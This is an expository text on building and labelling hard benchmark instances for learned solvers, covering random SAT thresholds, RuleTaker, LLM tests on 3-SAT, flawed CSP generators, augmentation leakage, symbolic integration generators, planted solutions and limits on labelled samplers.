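The easy regions also contain some very hard formulas. Gent and Walsh tested a version of the constant-probability model that discards empty and single-part clauses. One formula with 100 variables took a basic solver over 350 million branches, or about a week of computing. That was more than the solver needed for a thousand formulas combined, all of the same size and from the hard region of random 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, such cases were so rare that Gent and Walsh ran 100,000 formulas at each ratio r of clauses to variables to find them. With 50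 variables, the worst formula at r = 2 took 98,996 branches, while the worst at r = 4.5, where the median formula was hardest, took 1,238.

Instances this rare hardly affect an accuracy score, but they can dominate an average running time. Their difficulty may also be specific to the solver. Gent and Walsh shuffled and relabelled the week-long formula, which leaves the underlying problem the same, and the solver found a solution on its first branch in more than half the versions.

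### RuleTaker and a harder version of it

RuleTaker, a dataset from 2020, shows how much this can matter for a published benchmark. It contains about 130,000 reasoning problems in simple English, like the earlier example about Bob, and language models did very well on it. Its rules can encode any 3-SAT formula, so in principle it could have contained very hard problems.

Richardson and Sabharwal translated the problems into logic and ran a conventional solver, Z3, on them. They counted decisions, where the solver has to choose a value after simplifying the problem, and conflicts, where it has to backtrack. The median number of decisions was zero, so for at least half the problems the solver never had to choose. The average was 6.6, so some problems did require choices, but even then the solver almost never had to backtrack (the average number of conflicts was 0.0).

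They then built a harder set from random 3-SAT formulas with five to seven variables, written in RuleTaker's style of English. They allowed a variable to repeat within a clause, so that some clauses shrank to two parts or one, as in the original data. Two models that had trained on RuleTaker took both tests:

| Test | Always giving the commonest answer | T5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | 43.0% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
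| Hard RuleTaker | 50.0% | 57.7% | 59.6% |

Both models lost about 39 percentage points or more and scored not far above chance. Most of the original score was therefore inflation if it was meant to show that the models had learned to reason from rules in general. The original test was closer to the right one for the narrower claim that they can follow chains of simple rules.

Difficulty may not explain the whole drop. A random formula also combines facts and rules in ways that the models hadn't seen in training, and an unfamiliar mixture can hurt accuracy even on easy problems. The new problems weren't very hard, since seven variables allow only 128 assignments, which a program could check almost instantly.

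### Training on hard instances

Richardson and Sabharwal also tested whether the choice of training problems mattered. They trained versions of T5 on ten-variable formulas drawn from near the threshold, from the easy extremes, or at random from the whole range, and tested each version on easy and hard problems with five to ten variables.

| Training problems | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
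| Easy extremes only | 88.4% | 77.1% |
| Whole range at random | 89.7% | 78.7% |
| Near the threshold | 92.4% | 86.4% |

Training on problems near the threshold raised accuracy on hard problems by about eight points compared with random sampling, and it raised accuracy on easy problems too. Sampling from the whole range was barely better than using only the extremes, probably because most of the range is easy and a model can remove most of its training error by learning cues that work there.

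The improvement didn't extend far beyond the problem sizes used in training. A T5 model trained on larger collections with 5 to 12 variables averaged 93.4% on new problems in that range. On hard problems it scored 80.7% with 20 variables, 61.4% with 40 and 51.8% with 50. Its accuracy on easy problems also fell, to 59.1% with 50 variables, even though counting clauses per variable works well on such problems. So the model apparently hadn't learned a general method of solving formulas, or even a version of the counting rule that worked on longer ones.

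### Recent language models near the threshold

T5 and RoBERTa are small models that predate chatbots. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested five language models from 2024 and early 2025 on about 5,000 formulas with up to ten variables. In one version, each clause became a person with likes and dislikes, and the model had to choose a menu that gave everyone at least one thing they wanted, or report that none exists.

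GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 had high accuracy when there were few or many clauses, but fell to about 10% in the hard region. DeepSeek R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before answering, did better in the hard region than the other four did in the easy regions. Its written reasoning often resembled a solver's search, with choices and backtracking.

Asking for a solution is a stricter test than asking for a yes or no, but a model can still get some answers right without solving the formula. With ten variables and ten clauses, a random assignment has a (7/8)^10, or 26%, chance of satisfying every clause. With ten variables at r = 4.27, the chance is 0.3%. At high ratios of clauses to variables, a model that always answers "no solution" is nearly always right. Hazra and colleagues found that the weaker models did better on formulas where a larger share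 of assignments worked, as one would expect if they were partly guessing. R1's accuracy stayed about the same.

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on larger formulas. In their first experiment, every formula had 75 variables and between 3.5 and 5.5 clauses per variable, with 320 formulas at each of five ratios. Models could score well on standard measures while tending to call every formula satisfiable, an answer that is nearly always correct at the lowest ratio. Most models' self-reported counts of the choices made while solving also didn't peak near the threshold, whereas a real solver's counts do.

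Zhang and colleagues then made pairs of formulas that differ only slightly, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only if the model got both right. A model that calls every formula satisfiable is 50% accurate but gets no credit, while one that guesses at random on each formula gets credit for 25% of the pairs. The models' ability to solve 3-SAT was very limited, particularly beyond 25 variables. GPT-5 did well on small formulas but got worse as they grew.

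Several reasoning models, including GPT-5, scored very high on paired 2-SAT formulas with more than 50 variables, so the number of variables can't be the only obstacle, although 3-SAT formulas near the threshold also have about four times as many clauses per variable, which makes them longer to read and work through. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the limit of about 25 variables is best treated as a result for that generation of models. Pairs have an advantage over a plain accuracy score whichever model is tested.

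### A flaw shared by four standard generators

A test builder can choose r so that counting clauses doesn't work as a shortcut. But a generator can also have a fault that no one notices for years, as happened with random constraint satisfaction problems. These resemble SAT, except that each variable can take more than two values. In exam timetabling, for example, the variables are exams, the values are time slots, and a constraint forbids certain pairs of slots for two exams.

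Researchers generated these problems with four standard methods, known as models A to D. All four use n variables with m possible values each. The setting p₁ controls the share of variable pairs that have a constraint, and p₂ controls the share of value pairs that each constraint forbids. The models differ only in whether each setting is an exact share or a probability.

In 1997, Achlioptas and co-workers proved that if p₂ is at least 1/m, all four almost surely produce unsolvable problems as n grows. Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues (2001) describe the cause in *Random Constraint Satisfaction*. A value is *flawed* if some neighbouring variable has no value compatible with it. A variable is flawed if all its values are, and a problem with a flawed variable can't have a solution. Large problems almost surely contain a flawed variable, which a solver can find with a simple local check, so they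 are easy to prove unsolvable.

If q is the probability that one constraint makes a given value flawed, then the probability of at least one flawed variable is roughly

$$1-\Big(1-\big(1-(1-q)^{p_1(n-1)}\big)^m\Big)^n.$$

Suppose a problem has 20 variables with three values each, a constraint between every pair of variables, and exactly three of the nine value pairs forbidden by each constraint. A value is flawed across one constraint only if the three forbidden pairs are the three that contain it, which is one of 84 equally likely choices. Each variable has 19 constraints, so the probability that a value is flawed is 1 − (83/84)^19, or about 0.20. All three values of one variable are flawed with probability 0.0084, and at least one of the 20 variables is flawed with probability 0.16. When Gent and colleagues generated 1,000 such problems, 14.3% had a flawed variable, and when they used 60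 variables, every problem had one.

When variables have more values, flawed variables become likely only in much larger problems. With ten values per variable, half the value pairs forbidden and 19 neighbours per variable, problems would need more than 10^17 variables before one in a thousand had a flawed variable. The proof concerns the limit as n grows, so it doesn't settle whether any particular experiment was affected.

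Gent and colleagues surveyed papers from four major conference series between 1994 and 1997. Every paper they considered used at least some settings to which the proof applied, but most of the problems were too small, or had too many values per variable, for flaws to matter. With 20 variables and ten values per variable, for example, a repaired generator gave almost the same results as the original. The lecture *Problems with Random Problems* reports that more than 40 papers used the four models and that some experiments at typical sizes were affected, but "fortunately not many".

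The results of affected experiments could be badly wrong, though. One published study used 100 variables with three values each and reported that half the problems were solvable at 92 constraints. Gent and colleagues reproduced this, finding 49.8% solvable. With their repaired generator and the same settings, 99.3% were solvable, so the flaws had made these settings look like part of the critical region.

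They attribute much of the difference to flawed variables, but in a sample of 100 of these problems, they found only four with a flawed variable. All 100 had flawed values, about 27 out of 300 on average. So most of the unsolvable problems probably failed through chain reactions, in which ruling out flawed values leaves other values with no compatible partner.

To repair this flaw, the generator first matches each value of one variable at random with a different value of the other, and it never forbids those pairs when it builds the constraint. Every value therefore keeps at least one allowed partner. Gent and colleagues proved that two of the repaired models avoid trivial unsolvability as long as p₂ is below one half. Gomes and Walsh report that later researchers found these problems may still become unsatisfiable at large sizes, for reasons that a somewhat stronger polynomial-time check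 can detect. They also report that Gao and Culberson proposed a further repair.

Gent and colleagues warned that flaws can distort comparisons between solvers by favouring those that check for them. Similarly, a network that learns to spot a value with no partner could score well on "unsolvable" problems without being able to search for a solution. Running a fast local check on every generated instance before training, and counting how many it settles by itself, would reveal this problem.

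### From 3-SAT to 4-SAT

Most tests of learned solvers on random formulas have used 3-SAT. Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, argue that this overstates the solvers' performance. Both 3-SAT and 4-SAT are NP-complete, but on random 3-SAT, conventional search methods can find solutions very close to the threshold. On random 4-SAT, whose threshold is 9.931, known methods stop working further below the threshold. Physicists relate this difference to the way solutions to 4-SAT break up into many separate clusters as the ratio of clauses to variables rises.

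Skenderi and colleagues generated formulas with 16 to 256 variables, using 3 to 5 clauses per variable for 3-SAT and 8 to 10 for 4-SAT. They trained two neural solvers, NeuroSAT and QuerySAT, on each problem and compared them with conventional search. They scored each method by the percentage of solvable formulas for which it found a solution, so guessing "satisfiable" doesn't raise a model's score.

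| Method | 3-SAT | 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.48% | 47.52% |
| QuerySAT | 92.38% | 66.57% |
| Simulated annealing | 98.75% | 82.61% |
| Focused Metropolis Search | 99.98% | 95.15% |

The best conventional method, Focused Metropolis Search, starts from a random assignment. It repeatedly picks an unsatisfied clause and tries changing the value of one of its variables. It always keeps changes that reduce the number of unsatisfied clauses and sometimes keeps ones that increase it. Its score fell about 5 points from 3-SAT to 4-SAT, while NeuroSAT's fell 37. Testing only on 3-SAT would make the neural solvers look like close competitors, even though they are far behind on 4-SAT.

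Part of the drop may come from how the two tests were set up. The 3-SAT formulas start at 70% of the threshold ratio and the 4-SAT formulas at 81%, so the 3-SAT test includes more of the easy region. The networks also trained on half as many 4-SAT formulas as 3-SAT formulas. A formula counted as solvable only if at least one of the methods solved it, usually a longer run of Focused Metropolis Search. Any solvable formula that no method solved is therefore missing from the scores, which makes them all slightly too high.

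Another of their measurements avoids the first of these problems. For each method, they estimated the highest ratio at which it would still find solutions to very large formulas. NeuroSAT's limit was 3.8 for 3-SAT, or 89% of the threshold, and at most 8.1 for 4-SAT, or 82%. Focused Metropolis Search reached about 98% of the threshold on 3-SAT and 99% on 4-SAT. The gap between learned and conventional solvers therefore widens on 4-SAT, though perhaps by less than it does in the scores.

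The scoring method also matters. About 94% of the 4-SAT formulas in their test sets were satisfiable, because nearly all the chosen ratios lie below the threshold. If the same formulas had been used as a yes-or-no test, a model that always answered "satisfiable" would have scored about 94%, roughly twice what NeuroSAT achieved by finding solutions.

### Threshold formulas and practical ones

Sampling near a threshold produces difficult instances, but they may have little in common with the ones people need to solve. Gent and colleagues give an example from exam timetabling at Edinburgh University in 1994. The problem amounted to colouring a graph of 59 exams and 485 conflicts with nine colours, one for each time slot. Because of how courses were organised, ten exams all conflicted with one another, so nine slots were not enough. In a random graph of the same size and density, the probability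 of such a group is less than 10^−14.

That group of ten largely determined the colouring program's performance. A solver that looks for such groups could settle the problem immediately, while one that doesn't could waste a lot of time. Random instances would almost never reveal this difference. Gomes and Walsh note that real structure can make problems much easier or much harder, so a solver's score on threshold formulas isn't even a reliable lower limit on its performance in practice.

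Solvers can also become specialised in random problems. In *Prioritized Unit Propagation with Periodic Resetting is (Almost) All You Need*, Si, Li and colleagues (2019) tested a basic prototype of one simple idea. The prototype would have ranked second in the random track of the international SAT competition in both 2017 and 2018, on instances that were meant to be hard. Doing well on such instances evidently doesn't require the range of techniques that other kinds of formula might.

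Some generators combine randomness with some realistic structure. One produces partly filled Latin squares, grids in which each symbol must appear once in every row and column, and the task is to determine whether they can be completed. Researchers proposed this problem because sports scheduling and the routing of fibre-optic signals involve similar constraints. It is artificial, however, and the chip company would still need formulas from its own logs. The specification keeps the 500 random formulas out of the main score because they test whether the model performs well when counting clauses doesn't help.

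## Labelling instances by construction, by augmentation or with a solver

The answer to a randomly generated formula is unknown until it is solved. A solver can label the chip company's 500 hard formulas, but it is too slow for millions of training instances. One option is to choose the answer first and build an instance that has it. Another is to solve a few thousand instances and make many altered copies of each, using only changes that can't affect the answer.

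| Source of the label | Why the label is right | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | The generator built the instance to have this answer | The instance carries traces of how the generator built it |
| Augmentation | A solver labelled the original, and the changes keep its answer | The changes differ between classes, and the copies resemble one another |
| Solver | A program worked out the answer | Instances that the program can't finish go missing |

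### Ninety-nine copies of each query pair

Yehuda and colleagues, who also proved a limit on what any fast generator of labelled hard problems can produce, studied augmentation on a database problem called conjunctive query containment. A conjunctive query asks for everything that meets several conditions at once. Suppose a table R lists parcels by sender, recipient and city. Query p asks for everyone who has sent a parcel to themselves, and query q asks for everyone who has sent a parcel at all:

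$$p(x) = R(x, x, z), \qquad q(x) = R(x, y, z).$$

Everyone in p's results is also in q's, whatever parcels the table lists, so the label for "does q contain p?" is yes. The label for the reverse question is no, because a single parcel to somebody else is a counterexample.

In general, q contains p exactly when you can replace q's variables with p's, leaving the output variable x unchanged, so that every condition in q becomes a condition in p. In the example, replacing y with x is enough. Such a replacement is a short proof that q contains p. But the number of possible replacements grows exponentially with the number of variables in q, and deciding whether one works is NP-complete.

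The experiment started from a set of *seed* pairs, about half of them positive. Yehuda and colleagues got that balance with the same idea as sampling formulas at the satisfiability threshold. They measured how constrained a query is by dividing its number of conditions by its number of variables. If q's value is far below 2/15 of p's, q almost always contains p, and if it is far above, q almost never does. Near 2/15 of p's value, both are about equally likely. Because the same procedure produces positive and negative seeds, surface features should be of little use for guessing the label.

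They labelled the seeds with a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, and made 99 altered copies of each. They then trained a recurrent neural network, which reads its input one symbol at a time. It was 94.2% accurate on 500,000 new pairs made by augmentation.

The network was less accurate on two other test sets: a balanced set of larger pairs and the complete set of 537 million short pairs. Always answering "no" scores above 90% on the complete set, so a network that scores below 94.2% there can beat this rule by at most about four percentage points.

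These results show that 94.2% was a poor guide to accuracy on other instances of the same problem, but not how much of the drop came from augmentation. As well as leaving out the rewriting, the complete set changes the size of the queries and the class balance. Class balance can't explain the drop on the balanced set, but the pairs there are larger, and the largest may fall outside the range of sizes that Yehuda and colleagues give for their sampling. Part of that drop could reflect the usual difficulty of handling inputs longer than those in training.

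A cleaner test would be to label new seeds with the theorem prover, matching the old ones in size and class balance, and use them without augmenting them. If the network did worse on these than on augmented pairs, augmentation would be the only remaining explanation.

### How safe changes can reveal the label

There is a good reason to suspect the augmentation. These are the changes that Yehuda and colleagues allowed:

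| If q contains p | If q does not contain p |
|---|---|
| Merge two variables in p | Merge two variables in q |
| Split a variable in q | Split a variable in p |
| Add a condition to p | Add a condition to q |
| Delete a condition from q | |
| Shuffle the conditions in p or in q | Shuffle the conditions in p or in q |

Every change keeps the label. Making p stricter or q looser preserves containment if q already contains p, and making q stricter or p looser can't create containment if q doesn't. But apart from shuffling, these changes tend to push positive pairs towards the region where nearly all random pairs are positive, and negative pairs towards the region where nearly all are negative. The seeds are near the boundary between these regions, where labels are hard to guess, so the copies' labels tend to be easier to guess than the seeds'.

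The lengths of the queries also help predict the label. Suppose that both queries in every seed have the same number of conditions, and that each change is chosen at random from the six available for positive pairs or the five for negative ones. A rule that answers "yes" whenever p has more conditions than q is then right about every negative pair, because none of the five changes makes p longer than q. It is right about a positive pair if at least one of the k changes added a condition to p or deleted one from q, which has probability 1 − (2/3)^k. The rule's accuracy is therefore 67% after one change, 85% after three and 99% after ten.

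In the real seeds, p could be longer than q, which makes this clue less reliable, and the network may not have used it. The example still shows that balanced seeds don't guarantee balanced copies. Anyone who augments data this way should compare features such as length and variable count between the classes before and after augmentation.

Changes that leave the problem exactly equivalent, such as shuffling conditions, don't have this drawback, and some can remove a bias. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) describes models that choose the order in which an algebra program processes three variables. In a widely used dataset, one of the six possible orders was best far more often than the others. In 2023 two groups fixed this by swapping the variables' names in each problem. Swapping names changes the best order in a known way,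 so the new problems could be labelled without further computation. Models trained on the original data did poorly on the rebalanced data, so they had partly learned which order was usually best. Models trained on the rebalanced data did well.

### What 500,000 related pairs are worth

Copies of the same seed are *siblings*, and a model that gets one right will often get the others right too. A large augmented test set therefore contains less information than its size suggests. If there are N items in groups of m, and the correlation between the results of two siblings is ρ, the effective sample size is

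$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With one original and 99 copies per seed, 500,000 pairs come from 5,000 seeds. If ρ is 0.5, N_eff = 500,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 9,900. For an accuracy of 94.2%, the standard error is then 0.23 percentage points, whereas ignoring the groups would give 0.03.

The value of 0.5 for ρ is an assumption. The test would be worth the full 500,000 independent pairs if the model's results on copies of the same seed were uncorrelated, and only 5,000 if the model always got all of a seed's copies right or all of them wrong. Extra copies soon stop helping, because with ρ at 0.5 even an unlimited number of copies of 5,000 seeds would be worth no more than 10,000 independent pairs. The solver's time is therefore better used on new seeds.

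Near-copies also occur in unaugmented data. Many problems in the three-variable dataset differ only in a single coefficient, for instance because a theorem prover sent a series of similar queries while working on one proof. Shafiq and colleagues report that keeping only one problem from each group with identical costs for all six variable orders shrank the dataset to a sixth of its size, and the models learned just as well.

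Siblings cause more serious trouble when some are in the training set and others in the test set. If someone pools the 500,000 pairs and holds out a random 10% for testing, each test pair has about 89 siblings in training. A program that finds the most similar training pair and copies its label could then score very well without being able to decide containment for new seeds, so the test would no longer detect memorisation.

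Dividing the seeds into training and test groups before making any copies prevents copies of the same seed from appearing in both. It doesn't remove clues introduced by altering the copies, because both groups are altered in the same way. Some unaltered seeds are also worth keeping for a separate test score.

### Three ways to generate an integral

Symbolic integration means finding a formula whose derivative is a given formula. It is a natural candidate for labelling by construction, because differentiation is mechanical and fast, while integration can be very hard. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to write the integral directly. They generated problems in three ways:

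- The forward generator writes a random function and asks a conventional program, SymPy, to integrate it. If SymPy fails, the generator discards the function.
- The backward generator writes a random function and differentiates it. The derivative becomes the problem, and the original function is the answer.
- The third generator uses integration by parts. It takes two random functions F and G with derivatives f and g. If the integral of fG is already in the dataset, it can work out the integral of Fg from ∫Fg = FG − ∫fG.

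All three methods give correct answers, but the problems they generate look very different. The table shows their average lengths in tokens, which are the numbers and symbols in a formula.

| Generator | Problem | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 18.9 | 49.6 |
| Backward | 70.2 | 21.3 |
| By parts | 17.5 | 26.4 |

Differentiating a complicated function usually makes it longer, so the backward generator produces long problems with short solutions. The forward generator produces short problems with long solutions, partly because it keeps only problems that SymPy can solve.

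Lample and Charton tested models on data from generators not used to train them. The models proposed 50 solutions to each problem and got credit if any was correct.

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

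If the goal were to solve forward problems, the backward model's score on its own test would overstate its performance by 72 percentage points. Lample and Charton explain that this model had learned that integration tends to shorten expressions, which isn't true of forward data. The other scores fit this explanation. The forward model did well on by-parts problems, which are about as short as forward problems and, like them, tend to have solutions longer than the problems themselves.

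Training on data from all three generators gave high scores on all three tests. But the tests come from the same generators, so the last row can't show how the model would do on a fourth kind of problem. The third row is more informative because that model wasn't trained on forward problems. Adding by-parts data doubled the backward model's score on forward problems, but that score was still about 40 points lower than its scores on the kinds of data the model had trained on.

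### Did the model beat Mathematica?

Lample and Charton also compared their model with commercial algebra software on 500 backward problems. They didn't use forward problems because conventional software had already solved all of them. With a single attempt per problem, the model solved 98.4%. Mathematica solved 84.0% with a limit of 30 seconds, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%.

Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, called the result impressive but said the claim to outperform Mathematica was much overstated. Every test problem was a derivative, usually a very long one with a much shorter integral. Davis argued that such problems are unusual, which explains why Mathematica's developers hadn't prioritized them.

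Several other kinds of problem were missing. One of Davis's examples is

$$\int \sin^2(e^{e^x}) + \cos^2(e^{e^x})\,dx.$$

The integrand looks complicated but equals 1, so the answer is x plus a constant. The backward and by-parts generators can't produce simple problems disguised in this way, and the forward generator is extremely unlikely to. The test data also lacked sums of one typical forward problem and one typical backward problem. A test in which every problem has an answer also can't penalise a model for always giving one. Most randomly chosen complicated functions have no integral that can be written in terms of ordinary functions. Davis expected Mathematica to give up or run out of time on those, and the model to write something wrong.

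Davis also raised the possibility that the model had learned to rely on the order of terms in a product. The derivative of f(g(h(x))) is a product of three terms, and a given differentiation program will probably always write them in the same order. The published results don't show whether the model relied on that order, but shuffling the terms in each test problem would be an easy way to find out.

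*Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) later supported the worry about sums. Models that did well on ordinary held-out data regularly failed to integrate the sum of two functions that they could integrate separately. They also often failed after small changes to a problem they could solve. The researchers searched for failures with hand-made tests and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters problems and keeps the ones most useful for finding errors.

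Some test problems were also near-copies of training problems. *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?* (Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues, 2019) compared the two sets while ignoring constants and signs, and about three quarters of the by-parts test problems matched a training problem. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (Barket, England and Gerhard, 2023) gives the shares of test problems that did not appear in training as 35% for forward data, 75% for backward data and 24% for by-parts data.

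This overlap can't explain most of the high scores, however. Even if the model solved every near-copy, so that all its errors were on the other problems, it would still have solved most of those. On backward data, 0.3% of all answers were wrong, which would be 0.4% of the other problems, leaving 99.6% solved. The same calculation gives at least 97.9% for by-parts data and 89% for forward data. The differences between generators seem to matter far more here than leakage between training and test sets.

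### Better generators for integrals

Barket and colleagues have since built generators to fill some of the gaps. Their 2023 generator, RISCH, starts from a function with unknown coefficients and follows the steps of the Risch algorithm, a classical integration method, to find which coefficients make it integrable. This gives more control over length, but the implementation could handle only a limited range of functions.

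Their next generator relies on Liouville's theorem, which states that if a function f has an elementary integral, meaning one made from the usual functions, then that integral has the form

$$\int f\,dx = v_0 + \sum_i c_i \log(v_i),$$

where the c's are constants and the v's are built from the same ingredients as f. Barket, England and Gerhard (2024), in *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions*, generate an expression of this form and differentiate it. That resembles the backward generator, but the logarithms make an important difference. To produce a problem containing 1/(x log x), for example, the solution has to contain log(log x), which a generator of random functions would rarely include in the right place. Putting the terms over a common denominator also tends to shorten the problem and lengthen the solution.

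In a sample of 100,000 problems, no two differed only in their coefficients. The problems were still longer than their solutions on average, though by much less than in backward data. A gap also remained between the forward problems and the new ones, and disguised problems like Davis's were still very unlikely.

Even with this variety, a model can do less well on problems from another source. Barket, England and Gerhard later trained models to choose which of Maple's 13 integration methods would give the simplest answer (*Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms*, 2025). They used a million problems, split evenly between six generators, and removed duplicates after masking most constants. Their best model chose an optimal method for nearly 90% of 70,000 held-out problems, but for 73% of 13,040 problems from Maple's own test suite.

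The test suite contains unit tests, user queries and bug reports collected over years, none of which came from the six generators. It has a slightly smaller share of problems with special functions, on which the model did better, but adjusting the held-out score to the same mix lowers it by only about a quarter of a point. The suite isn't a random sample of what users ask, since people report bugs when something goes wrong, so 73% may understate the model's accuracy in ordinary use. Even so, a drop of about 17 points after so much effort on the training data suggests that adding generators doesn't remove the need for an independent test.

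The model still beat Maple's existing method of choosing, which is more useful for Maple's users to know than either percentage. According to Shafiq and colleagues, researchers had no agreed benchmark for symbolic integration as of November 2026, although a collection of more than 72,000 problems exists for RUBI, another integration program.

### Formulas built around a solution

For SAT, the simplest construction is to *plant* a solution. The generator randomly assigns true or false to each variable, then draws random clauses and discards any that the assignment violates, so the finished formula is always satisfiable. One of the generators for SimpleLogic, a set of logic puzzles in plain English, also chooses the truth values before it writes the rules.

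Discarding those clauses leaves a trace. Three variables can appear in a clause with eight patterns of negation, and the planted assignment violates one of them. In the seven that remain, the assignment makes one part true in three patterns, two parts true in three, and all three parts true in one. The average share of true parts is therefore

$$\frac{3\cdot 1 + 3\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 3}{7\cdot 3} = \frac{4}{7},$$

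or 57%, compared with 50% in a random formula. So variables that are true in the planted solution appear more often without negation, and variables that are false appear more often with it.

At 4.27 clauses per variable, each variable appears about 13 times. Setting each variable to true if it appears more often unnegated than negated, and to false otherwise, gives the planted value for about 70% of variables, which is a much better starting point for a search than a random guess. With more clauses per variable, this rule matches the planted value more often, and the formula becomes even easier to solve.

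The trace can also reveal the label. Suppose a test combines planted formulas as the satisfiable class with ordinary random formulas that a solver has shown to be unsatisfiable, all with 100 variables and 427 clauses. Each variable has an imbalance, which is the number of times it appears without negation minus the number of times it appears negated. The sum of the squared imbalances averages about 1,280 for random formulas and 1,615 for planted ones. By a normal approximation, a rule that uses only this sum, without looking for a satisfying assignment, would be right about 80% of the time, and about 95% of the time with 400 variables.

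Later schemes hide the solution better. One plants two opposite assignments and discards any clause that either of them violates. This removes the patterns in which all three parts of a clause are true, or all three are false, under the first assignment. Across the six remaining patterns, each part is true as often as it is false, so counting negations no longer helps. Pairs of variables still provide some evidence, because two parts of the same clause have the same truth value in only a third of cases rather than half. This is harder to exploit, since most pairs of variables in a large formula never share a clause.

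Another scheme keeps a single planted assignment but makes clauses with more true parts less likely. It gives a clause with t true parts a weight of q^t. The share of true parts is exactly one half when

$$q^2 + q - 1 = 0, \qquad q \approx 0.618.$$

With a smaller q, the counts point away from the planted solution, so a search that follows them starts in the wrong direction.

These schemes remove particular clues, but they don't make a planted formula equivalent to a random satisfiable one. They also produce only satisfiable formulas. A generator can guarantee that a formula is unsatisfiable by inserting a small contradiction, such as all eight patterns of negation on the same three variables, but then a model can learn to detect it. An evaluator who wants both classes to come from the same process usually has to draw random formulas and solve them.

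### Instances that the solver can't finish

Solver labels avoid these traces, but some instances take longer to solve than any practical time limit allows. Dropping these unlabelled instances makes the test easier, because they are usually among the hardest.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 formulas, 800 are easy and 200 are hard. The solver solves all the easy ones but times out on 150 of the hard ones. A model is 95% accurate on easy formulas and 60% accurate on hard ones, whether or not the solver finishes.

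| Formulas counted | Correct | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 880 | 1,000 | 88.0% |
| Only those the solver settled | 790 | 850 | 92.9% |

Dropping the time-outs inflates the score by about five points and can also change the class balance. A solver may find a satisfying assignment early, but it has to rule out every assignment to show that a formula is unsatisfiable. If most of the time-outs are unsatisfiable, the remaining test contains too few negative instances.

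The forward generator for integrals has the same bias, because it keeps only functions that SymPy can integrate. Lample and Charton found that SymPy could solve 30% of the backward test, so labelling those problems with SymPy would have omitted about 70% of them, even though they all have solutions. The forward-trained model did solve some problems that SymPy couldn't, but a score on forward data can't measure how often it does this.

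A longer time limit or a second solver that works differently can settle more formulas. If some remain unsettled, the evaluator can report a range for the model's accuracy. In the example, counting the model's answers on all 150 unsettled formulas as wrong gives an accuracy of 79%, and counting them all as right gives 94%. The true accuracy must lie within this range, and here it is 88%. If the range is too wide to be useful, too much of the test is still unsettled.

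Some tasks can be scored without a label, because a program can often check a model's output directly, such as a satisfying assignment or an integral, even when no solver found an answer. Time-outs then mainly affect the solver's own score. When Lample and Charton compared their model with Mathematica, they extended Mathematica's time limit to three minutes and calculated that it would have scored at most 86.2% even if it had solved every problem on which it still timed out. The time limit therefore can't explain the model's lead on those problems, although the choice of backward problems may.

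## What no fast generator of labelled hard problems can do

The length of a query can reveal an augmented pair, negation counts can reveal a planted formula, and discarding time-outs can make a test too easy. A test builder can repair each of these faults after finding it, but Yehuda and colleagues proved that one kind of fault is unavoidable. Under a standard assumption, any fast generator of correctly labelled instances of an NP-hard problem must leave some instances out, and deciding the instances it does produce is no longer NP-hard. A problem is *NP-hard* if a program can translate every problem in NP into it, in polynomial time and without changing any answers. SAT and query containment are both NP-hard.

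The assumption is that NP and coNP differ, so that no kind of proof is short for every unsatisfiable formula.

### Labelled samplers

A *labelled sampler* for a yes-or-no problem is a program that takes a size n, flips some coins, and outputs an instance of size n with a label that is always correct. The program may choose the label first and build an instance to match, or work in any other order.

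A sampler is *efficient* if its running time is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. It is *complete* if, at every large enough size, every instance has a non-zero chance of appearing. Yehuda and colleagues ask for efficiency because training takes millions of instances, and for completeness because a model may do badly on kinds of instance that the sampler never produces.

A program that writes random 3-SAT formulas is fast and can write any formula, but it isn't a labelled sampler, because it doesn't output whether each formula is satisfiable. Adding a solver with no time limit makes it a complete labelled sampler, but not an efficient one.

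Planting a solution is efficient and can produce every satisfiable formula, because each one has at least one satisfying assignment that the generator could have chosen at the start. So for SAT, the difficulty lies entirely in generating the unsatisfiable formulas.

### The coin flips prove the label

Suppose a generator makes unsatisfiable formulas by hiding eight contradictory clauses among hundreds of others. Someone given one of these formulas may have trouble showing that it's unsatisfiable. But if they also have a record of the generator's coin flips, they can rerun the generator with those flips. If it outputs the same formula with the label "unsatisfiable", this proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, because the generator never mislabels anything.

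The record of coin flips is short, because a program that runs for n³ steps can flip at most n³ coins. Checking the record takes about as long as the original run. The same check works for positive labels and for any other efficient sampler.

Every yes answer and every no answer therefore has a short proof. This puts the *generated task*, finding the label of an instance that came from the sampler, in both NP and coNP. Membership in these classes requires only that the proofs exist. A model being tested is given the formula but not the coin flips, so the label may still be hard to work out.

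### What follows if NP and coNP differ

If NP and coNP differ, SAT has no sampler that is both efficient and complete. Such a sampler could produce every unsatisfiable formula above some size, and the coin flips that produce each one would prove it unsatisfiable. (A checker could store the answers for the finite number of smaller formulas.) Every problem in NP translates into SAT, so every no answer to an NP problem would also have a short proof, consisting of the translation and the coin flips. NP would then lie inside coNP, and swapping yes and no shows that coNP would lie inside NP, so the two classes would be equal. The same argument works for any other NP-hard problem.

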